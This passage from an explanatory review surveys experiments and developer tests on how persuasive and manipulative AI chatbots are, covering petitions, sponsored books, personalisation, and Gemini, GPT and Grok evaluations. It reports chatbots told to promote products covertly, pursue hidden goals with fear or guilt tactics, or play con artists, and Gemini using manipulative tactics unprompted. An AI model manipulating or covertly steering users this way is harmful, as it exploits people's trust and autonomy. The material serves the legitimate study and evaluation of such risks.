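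The comparison between strategies is more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to win signatures. Asking people to plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose among all the strategies got the best result. In both experiments, attitudes changed most where people said they had learned most, but signing showed no such pattern.

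A further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests a reason. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already had. Someone who has long opposed cages for pigs doesn't need more facts about them, but may sign if asked to do it now. The researchers checked that supporters' attitudes hadn't changed less merely because they had no room left to move up the scale. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result fits an old distinction in politics between winning people over and getting supporters to turn out.

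### Steering people towards a sponsored book

Advertisers care more about what people buy than about their opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, to receive after the study. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

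| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

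The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as having identified nothing. The cleanest comparison is between the two unlabelled chatbots that showed the same sponsored books first, one neutrally and one with active promotion. The promoting chatbot's text raised the share by 34 percentage points. When that chatbot hid its aim, it was harder to detect, but its advantage over the search page fell by about half. The five models didn't differ significantly, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than the choice of model.

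The 34-point rise is in the share of people, not on an attitude scale, and the choice was easy to influence because a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of their book, about two-thirds took the money, so for most people the chatbot had changed a decision worth less than a dollar. Those it had persuaded were no more likely than the others to give up their book. After learning about the promotion, only about 5% more of the participants in those groups switched to the cash.

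### Testing for changes in beliefs and behaviour

Google's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The petition results suggest that a developer needs to measure beliefs and behaviour separately and look for the most effective instructions for each. A tester who used the facts-and-evidence instruction throughout, because it had worked best on attitudes, would have underestimated how many signatures the same models could win.

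It is unclear whether a model must change both beliefs and behaviour to reach the threshold. An AI that moved existing sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind might not reach it under a strict reading, even though an extremist group could do great harm with it.

The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants gave up an email address, a few pence or a book they mostly valued at under a dollar. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of behaviour with higher stakes, such as vaccination. If attitudes poorly predict who will sign a petition, signatures may be just as poor at predicting who would hand over their savings or join a riot.

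## Experiments on whether tailoring to the individual adds persuasive power

A chatbot that persuades someone after reading their profile might have persuaded them just as well without it. To find out how much tailoring adds, researchers have to give the same persuader profiles of some people but not others. The largest experiment to do this with AI found a gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Several smaller experiments found larger gains, but the best-known one's claim that personal data made the AI significantly more persuasive has been withdrawn.

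### How to isolate the effect of a profile

In the simplest design, one model tries to persuade two groups of people of the same position, but for one group it also receives facts about each person, such as their age and political party. If that group's opinions move further than the other group's, by more than chance would explain, the cause is either those facts or the instruction to use them.

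To tell these apart, researchers need a third group, for which the model receives someone else's profile. The model still writes as if it knew the reader, perhaps in a warmer or more specific style, but its assumptions about them are wrong. If the wrong profile works as well as the right one, people are responding to the appearance of personal attention, not to the accuracy of the details.

In an invented example, a model argues for a new tram line, and every group starts with an average agreement of 50 out of 100:

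| Group | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 50 |
| Model without a profile | 58 |
| Model with somebody else's profile | 59 |
| Model with the right profile | 60 |

The model shifted people's opinions by 10 points when it had the right profile, and would have shifted them by 8 without any personal data. Tailoring therefore added 2 points, only 1 of which depended on the profile being correct. Many readers of the headline "personalised AI shifts opinions by 10 points" would credit the personal data with all 10, even though the headline is accurate.

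Small additional effects also require large samples to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 150 people per group for a good chance of detecting the AI's 8-point effect. They need about 2,450 per group to detect the 2 points from tailoring, because an effect a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many people. Adjusting for people's starting opinions lowers both numbers but leaves the ratio the same.

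There is also a limit to what a perfect profile could add. Suppose half the city worries about the tram's cost and half about its noise. An argument about someone's own worry moves them 6 points, and an argument about the other worry moves them 2. Sending everyone the cost argument produces an average shift of 4 points, and perfect tailoring raises it to 6. A profile that identifies the right worry three times out of four raises it only to 5, and one that is wrong more often than right does worse than sending everyone the same argument.

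If each argument affects everyone equally, data about individuals can't help a persuader choose a better argument for each person. The advert experiments by Coppock and colleagues suggest that political messages often have nearly the same effect on everyone.

### GPT-4 in debates, and a correction

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates lasted ten minutes, with fixed stages for opening, rebuttal and conclusion. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments.

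Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then compared the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent:

| Opponent | Compared with | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | Human without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | Human without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
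| Human with personal data | Human without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The famous 81.2% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The other often-quoted figure, 64.4%, is the same result expressed as a probability (an odds ratio of 1.812 gives 1.812 ÷ 2.812). It means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the better persuader 64.4% of the time, not that 64.4% of people changed their minds. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage over the human was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

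Only the last row isolates what personal data added for GPT-4. The original paper gave this difference a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and corrected the value to 0.07. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an advantage.

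The experiment was too small to show whether tailoring helps, and the corrected estimate is still large, so the result isn't evidence that tailoring fails. Each GPT-4 condition had 150 participants, and detecting a gain of this size reliably would take roughly 350. The comparison between humans and GPT-4 without data is just as uncertain. The interval allows for GPT-4 being somewhat worse or a good deal better, although the result is often described as a draw.

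The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. That claim also needs some caution, because neither GPT-4 nor the humans were significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. The humans had no extra time to read the profile and use it in their arguments, which a model can do immediately.

The debate format also complicates the result, because participants in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by stopping people from persuading themselves. Its writing style hardly changed when it had the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect it chose different points to raise.

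Dalmiere and colleagues treated the 81.2% as a measure of what personalisation adds and used it to set the sample size for their own experiment, which covered ten issues where the debates had changed opinions most. When GPT-4's tailored texts did no better than neutral ones, the researchers said they could not reproduce the earlier gain. However, nobody in their experiment debated with GPT-4 or read untailored arguments by it, so the experiment can't show what the profile added either.

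### Larger tests on political opinions

The levers study was far larger and gives a much more precise answer. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring. First, they included the participant's starting score and written explanation of it in the model's instructions. Second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with the person's starting view and nine other facts, including their age, party, trust in AI and how important they found the issue. Third, they gave the same information to the reward model that chose among draft replies.

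The average gain across all three methods was 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation in the study. No method added more than a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added about five times the average gain and required no personal data.

This result is compatible with the debate experiment, despite appearing to contradict it. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to a rise of about 3% in the odds, which is within the debates' corrected interval of −2.9% to +127.6%. The debates may therefore have been a noisy measurement of the same small effect. The levers result can't be a noisy measurement of the debates' 48.7% rise in the odds, because that rise would be about 5.5 points, far outside the levers interval.

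Single messages have produced similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a message for each participant using that participant's personal data. The experiment also included untargeted messages and messages written for the wrong profile. GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the targeted ones were not significantly more persuasive than the untargeted ones.

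Teeny and Matz warned against treating this result as proof that AI can't make tailoring work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring. The levers study has since found a very small one.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with customised messages and with interactive ones. Neither type was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The levers study, however, found an advantage of about 3 points for conversation, so smaller experiments may miss effects of that size. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved a personalised AI, which came from the GPT-4 debates.

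### Messages matched to personality

Studies of personality have found more support for tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. Its seven sub-studies involved 1,788 people, an average of about 255 each.

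Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, investigated what they called a "manipulation machine", in which software infers someone's personality from what they read and a language model rewrites political adverts to suit it. In two studies, matched adverts were more persuasive than unmatched ones, though the researchers described the effects as rather small. Two more studies showed that software can produce and validate such adverts automatically and in large numbers. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings about targeting in three further studies, and the matched adverts kept their advantage.

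In the two comparisons by Simchon and colleagues, people rated how persuasive the adverts were. Someone can rate an advert as persuasive because it suits their taste and still vote as before, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a change in the person's own opinion.

Matching can also make a message worse, which may be one reason for the mixed results. For example, a model advertising running shoes to a sociable person might write about group runs and leave out the best reason to buy the shoes, which is that they are comfortable. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three studies with 618 people. When the model could freely change what it said about a product or activity for each personality, matching had limited and inconsistent effects. It worked reliably only when the messages kept to the core features and varied in style.

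In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had 400 people compare adverts that AI and human experts had written to suit people high in openness or neuroticism. People preferred the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a draw. This suggests that AI tailors adverts about as well as experts do, but the study included no generic adverts for comparison, so it doesn't show whether tailoring made either set more persuasive.

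In a second experiment, 800 people compared adverts based on general appeals such as authority, popularity or scarcity, and chose the AI-generated ones 59.1% of the time. The AI's advantage was clearest in this experiment, where the adverts weren't tailored to individuals, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Right and wrong profiles in donation appeals

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored messages in two experiments. Each participant read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The tailored posts addressed one of 24 groups, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. When the tailoring was wrong, an older, religious, right-leaning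 man, for example, would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, against 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

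The second experiment reused the AI's posts from the first. The human posts were new, and people wrote the tailored ones for readers like themselves. Readers rated the AI's correctly tailored posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and its wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive (4.55).

If Caffier and colleagues had left out the generic posts, the gap between right and wrong profiles would have looked like a benefit of tailoring. The penalty for a wrong profile also matters for campaigns, because companies' data about people contain mistakes. Real mistakes would usually be smaller than those in the study, though, since its wrong profiles differed from the reader in every respect.

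### Adjusting to heart rate and pupil size

Besides using a profile written beforehand, a chatbot can adapt to a person's reactions as a device measures them during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the chatbot argued against opinions they held. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through the experiment.

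Before they knew, participants rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the adapting chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations and towards the ordinary one in 12 of 46. Opinion change differed by an average of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

These are large effects for a method that people can't see, but it isn't clear that the bodily signals caused them. The ordinary chatbot lacked both the measurements and the instruction to adapt. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which could have made it more persuasive whatever the measurements showed. The experiment had no group in which the chatbot received the same instruction but another person's measurements, which would have been the equivalent of a wrong profile.

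An earlier check by Wei and colleagues showed that the measurements affected what the model wrote. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost every reply when the model had both the data and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. The model may still have misread people's feelings. The finding comes from 24 participants in one university's networks, so it is best treated as a reason for a larger experiment.

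### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Most of these experiments involved a single message or conversation, while many people talk to the same assistant every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and character. In another, it had summaries of the previous days' conversations. In the control group, it had neither.

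The chatbot gave advice rather than arguing for a set view, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about persuasion. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent or useful. These ratings rose over the five days in every group, including the one whose chatbot kept no memory from one day to the next, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

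After the first day, people in both personalised groups said they were less willing to follow the advice than people in the control group. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations in the questionnaire group and 0.35 in the conversation-summary group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it has too much personal information too soon. But on the first day the summary group's chatbot had no summaries, only the instruction to personalise, so the instruction may have caused most of the difference. The gap then narrowed, mainly in the questionnaire group.

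Two other results fit the worry about persuasion better. At the end of the study, participants did a task in which the chatbot suggested uses for a household object. Those whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. The number of personal facts they revealed per conversation also rose faster over the days than in the control group, and a persuader could use those facts later. Neither result came from the main tests the researchers had planned, so both need repeating.

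### Why the results disagree

Tailoring may add little partly because many profiles are thin. A person's age and party, for example, reveal little about why they oppose a tram line. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the levers study the model often had the person's own account of their view, and tailoring still added very little persuasive power.

A profile may also add little in a conversation because people soon state their objections, and a chatbot can then answer them without a profile. If this were the main reason for the small gains, tailoring should help more in fixed messages, where the reader can't reply. But Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring did not make fixed political messages significantly more persuasive.

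A strong general case may leave little for tailoring to add, since an AI that makes dozens of claims in a conversation will often cover the listener's main concern by accident. A short advert has room for only one or two points, so choosing the right ones matters more. This explanation fits the positive results for adverts and ChatGPT's short appeals, but not the results for the political messages.

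The studies also measured different outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues measured outcomes including how effective people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate. The levers study measured opinions on policy. Personality may have more effect on which phone advert someone likes than on their view of a tax.

Small experiments exaggerate the effects they detect. With 150 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference has to be nearly 6 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.43 points, any significant result would overstate it at least 13 times over. Journals and readers also tend to pay more attention to positive results, so the literature can make tailoring look more effective than it is.

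For mass political persuasion, the large experiments deserve the most weight. They suggest that a campaign's chatbot would be almost as persuasive without data on people's age, party and opinions. Rules on personal data may still be worth having for privacy, but they would do little to limit this kind of influence.

### Long histories, single targets and fraud

None of these experiments gave a persuader months of someone's real chat history. Akbulut and colleagues list emails, browsing records and calendars as other sources they did not test, and told their model not to speculate about the person beyond the facts it had. An assistant with such records might work out that a user is lonely, in debt or angry with a brother, which a survey of age and political party would not show.

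A long history could also show what has persuaded that person before. The reward model in the levers study learned which replies persuade people in general. A system that had argued with one user a hundred times could learn which replies persuade that user, if it found out afterwards whether they had changed their mind.

An average over thousands of volunteers is also weak evidence of how well tailoring would work on a single important target. An average gain of 0.43 points could include a large effect on a few people, and an intelligence service trying to influence a minister would care only whether tailoring worked on that minister.

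Scam emails use personal details to make the sender's false identity believable, which a generic email can't do however well written it is. Political messages use them for a different purpose, so the small gains from tailoring in political experiments are a poor guide to what it adds to a scam.

To test properly whether long conversation histories make an AI more persuasive, researchers would need people who had used an assistant for months and agreed to let an AI persuader read their conversations. The persuader would see the participant's own history in one group, a stranger's in another, and none in a third. Outside researchers would find it hard to recruit thousands of people on those terms. Companies that run assistants with memory already store the conversations, so they could run the test more easily than anyone else if their users consented.

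## Tests that developers and evaluators run on models

A company that releases new models every few weeks needs tests it can finish in days. The cheapest tests of persuasion are games between two AI models, which need no volunteers. Ratings of written arguments cost more, and trials in which thousands of people talk to a model cost the most. A bad result on any of these tests is a warning sign, but a good result on the cheaper ones is only weak evidence that the model is not a persuasion risk.

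### A word game between two models

In OpenAI's game MakeMeSay, one model (the attacker) receives a secret codeword and has to get another model (the defender) to say it. The attacker can't use the word itself. If the codeword were "umbrella", the attacker might chat about a wet holiday and ask what the defender had packed. The attacker loses if the defender guesses what the codeword is or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

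xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses this game as its only test of harmful manipulation. Playing against Grok 3 Mini, a small older model, Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, while its predecessor Grok 4 had won 13%. xAI doesn't give the number of games. With 100 each, a gap of 5 points would be well within chance.

xAI reasons that the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation, so a model that plays it badly is unlikely to pose a significant risk. This follows only if the game and real persuasion need the same skills. The game rewards steering a conversation towards a word while hiding the aim. Someone who wants to change a voter's mind can state the aim openly, and needs good arguments.

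An earlier experiment with people gives a reason to doubt xAI's inference. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), Grok 4, which lost 87% of its word games, argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at American state colleges. It raised the share of people in favour by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video advert featuring a human advocate.

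### OpenAI's earlier tests

While persuasion was still one of its tracked risks, OpenAI also used a game called MakeMePay. One model plays a con artist who asks for a donation, and the other plays someone who has just received some money. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got a payment in 57% of these conversations and won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. Its MakeMeSay win rate is nine times that of Grok 4.20, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the companies used different defenders.

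The ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum whose users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Models wrote replies to such posts, and human raters scored them for persuasiveness alongside replies by forum users. OpenAI placed its o1 model between the 80th and 90th percentile, meaning that raters found its reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one 80% to 90% of the time. But the raters were judging the arguments, and may not have changed their own minds. The test also used single replies, so it didn't measure how well a model answers objections.

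In 2024, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o changed people's opinions. In a test with more than 3,800 Americans, spoken conversations with the model shifted political opinions 65% as far as conversations with humans did, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later. Text from GPT-4o was more persuasive than professionally written articles in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI rated the model just inside the Medium level for persuasion. These trials were much better evidence than the games because they tested persuasion on real people and compared the model with humans.

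In February 2025, OpenAI offered deep research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources, in ChatGPT but not to outside developers. In its paper on the model, OpenAI at first linked this restriction to a review of how it assessed persuasion, but later said the two were unrelated. Two months later, it stopped tracking persuasion.

### How well a simulated person stands in for a real one

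An AI that stands in for the person being persuaded costs almost nothing to use. Because it can't be harmed, testers can give the persuader instructions that would be unethical in a trial with people. But it is hard to know whether the stand-in reacts as a person would.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy with human participants and with a second model playing a participant. They then calculated the share of Gemini's replies that contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt.

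| Gemini's instructions | Replies with a manipulative tactic, real people | Replies with a manipulative tactic, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a hidden goal and use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation ranked the two sets of instructions correctly but more than doubled both rates. Akbulut and colleagues think real and simulated participants behaved differently in the conversations. A developer could therefore use simulated people to check whether a new version manipulates more than the last one, but not to estimate how often users will encounter manipulation.

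These figures describe the persuader's behaviour and don't show whether a simulated persuadee changes its mind when a person would. That is harder to simulate accurately and matters more for a capability threshold. Akbulut and colleagues gave each simulated participant a level of expertise and a level of resistance, and the instructions for low resistance described a tendency to accept the assistant's advice. A measure of how often such participants gave in would depend heavily on the tester's instructions.

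Researchers could validate simulated persuadees by running them against several models whose effect on people is already known and checking whether the models rank in the same order. Grok 4's results in word games differed from its results in conversations with people, which suggests that at least one cheap substitute for testing on people might fail.

### Nine trials with 10,101 people

In Google DeepMind's main test, the model tries to persuade human participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine trials of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

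Each trial had three phases. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on how to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. Then they learned more about the subject in one of three randomly assigned ways:

- **Non-AI baseline.** They turned over information cards that mostly favoured one side.
- **Non-explicit steering.** They talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
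- **Explicit steering.** They talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. At the end, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy trials, they could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could invest a further bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and in health, they could give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. They could also ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

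The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured. They counted it as strengthened if someone already on that side, or exactly neutral, moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

### Strong effects in finance, weak ones in health

The study reports odds ratios, but its counts also give the share of people in each group:

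| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini did best in finance, where it also strengthened existing preferences more often than the cards did (49% against 17% under explicit steering). In policy, it changed beliefs and won more petition signatures, but the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In health, neither version of Gemini had a clear effect on behaviour, and the version without manipulative instructions was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

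The health result is less reassuring than it looks because the health cards used for comparison, which were written as reviews by ordinary users, changed more minds than the policy and finance cards did. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to the text it had been given. Removing that training might make it more persuasive on health.

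The finance result, by contrast, may overstate the effect of persuasion. Participants may have learned more about the funds by asking questions than by reading cards, which would have made them more confident in their choice and more willing to invest the bonus. Good teaching might therefore explain some of the effect.

Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. Indian participants were more willing to act on health and policy, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A company that tests only in the UK could therefore miss a risk among its Indian users.

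### More manipulation without much more success

In the policy trials, explicit instructions more than tripled the share of Gemini's replies that contained a manipulative tactic, but Gemini flipped only slightly more beliefs. The two versions of Gemini did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. How often Gemini used manipulative tactics was therefore a poor predictor of how much it influenced people, at least for these instructions and this subject.

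In the health conversations, the explicit instructions raised the rate of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether the tactics caused the increase or the longer instructions made Gemini livelier.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it cast doubt on other sources of information or blamed an outside group. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because Gemini chose its tactics during each conversation. It might have turned to guilt only after someone resisted its other arguments, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

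The counts are rough because another language model did the counting, and it was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Human judges did not solve this problem. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts agreed only slightly with the language model and not at all with laypeople.

Counting manipulative tactics is still useful because manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 8.8% of its replies even though nobody had told it to. But these counts can't replace measuring whether people change their minds.

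### From the trial to a release decision

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, four months before it published the nine trials. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller trial with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 saw cards. The company relied mainly on this trial because its threshold concerns how well a model can manipulate people when someone misuses it.

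Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, with and without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level and that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

Outsiders can't easily check the second claim, because the section on manipulation doesn't specify what odds ratio would trigger the alert or how the company would use an odds ratio to estimate severe harm. For cyberattacks, by contrast, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. The model then completed none of 13 harder challenges, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level.

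The lack of a significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weak evidence that the models were equal. If half of all participants act as the chatbot wants, two equally persuasive models could differ by nearly 7 percentage points through chance alone, even with 421 people per model. If each new version gained 3 points on the last, trials this size might find no significant increase each time while the total gain became large. Comparing each version with the same fixed set of cards, as Google DeepMind also does, helps to avoid this.

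The choice of subject and country may have mattered more. The UK trial measured petitions and donations, and the later study found much larger effects on belief in finance. Someone setting an alert level from the UK results alone would not have known to expect these larger effects.

Google DeepMind also tested what the model is willing to write by having outside testers send it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. It reported few overtly harmful replies. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request to persuade in its test.

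Developers release models so often that large trials are hard to repeat for each one. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 18 Gemini entries that the company published or updated in the year after the Gemini 3 Pro entry, though some cover image or audio models. Under the Gemini 3 Pro report, a new version gets a further risk assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company decides this using tests of skills such as reasoning, coding and languages.

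Using a coding score to trigger a full assessment could miss a change in persuasiveness like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o in the levers study. A small persuasion trial for each important update, even with a few hundred people, would be a more direct trigger.

King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images next, as well as models that act as agents. It is also looking for ethical ways to test persuasion on deeply held personal beliefs.

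### Seven models on the same two issues

Developers test their own models with their own methods, so their results can't show whose model is most persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on the same two issues, in-state tuition for illegal immigrants and a $15 minimum wage. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, included 19,145 Americans in total. The placebo groups mostly watched a video unrelated to politics.

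The benchmark measures the rise in the share of people who take the chatbot's side, so its numbers aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. In the August experiment, the four chatbots raised this share by an average of 20.3 percentage points on tuition, compared with 13.5 for the human advocate's video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. A technical fault stopped the minimum-wage video from playing, so Chen and colleagues took the 5.9 figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

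The comparison is useful because campaigns buy such adverts. But the adverts lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over several exchanges. The chatbots' lead may therefore reflect the amount of argument people received as well as its quality. Adverts can also reach people who would never start a conversation with a chatbot.

Claude models had the largest average effect in both experiments, and Grok 4 generally had the smallest. In November, the averages were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise, Claude's lead over Grok was 6 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 is uncertain. A model's danger also depends on who could misuse it and how many people they could reach, so these results don't show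 that Claude was the most dangerous model.

The order depended heavily on the instructions. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the instruction to supply information that had worked best in the levers study:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
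| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain instruction and last with the information instruction. This was probably not chance, because the information instruction had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect in August, from 17.1 points to 12.7. A tester who used the information instruction because it worked best in the levers study would have measured barely half of GPT-5's effect. Testers evidently have to find the best way to bring out persuasiveness separately for each model.

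Chen and colleagues looked for the reason by having one language model compare conversations and propose persuasion strategies, and another rate 4,790 conversations for the ten strategies that emerged. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 stood out for urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, and these appeals were associated with the largest changes of opinion. Citing sources and numbers was barely associated with opinion change, whereas in the levers study persuasion rose with the number of fact-checkable claims.

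The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the earlier researchers counted claims, while Chen and colleagues had a model rate how prominent the evidence was on a scale of 1 to 5. A chatbot may also be more likely to suggest signing a petition once someone has started to agree, in which case the appeal would result from persuasion rather than cause it.

Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in which a chatbot did not argue for its assigned side. In that conversation, Claude discussed both sides. The effects were larger when chatbots argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. The two groups of participants held different views to begin with, so the gap may reflect the participants or the two issues more than the models. The researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

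### What an adequate test would include

A test would need six features to support a claim that a model is *not* dangerously persuasive. Most of them guard against errors that could arise in a simpler test.

The model being tested should be trained for persuasion and given the best instructions found for it. It should try to persuade real people from more than one country, on more than one kind of subject. Human experts should argue for the same positions, to show what the model adds beyond the help a campaign or fraudster could already hire.

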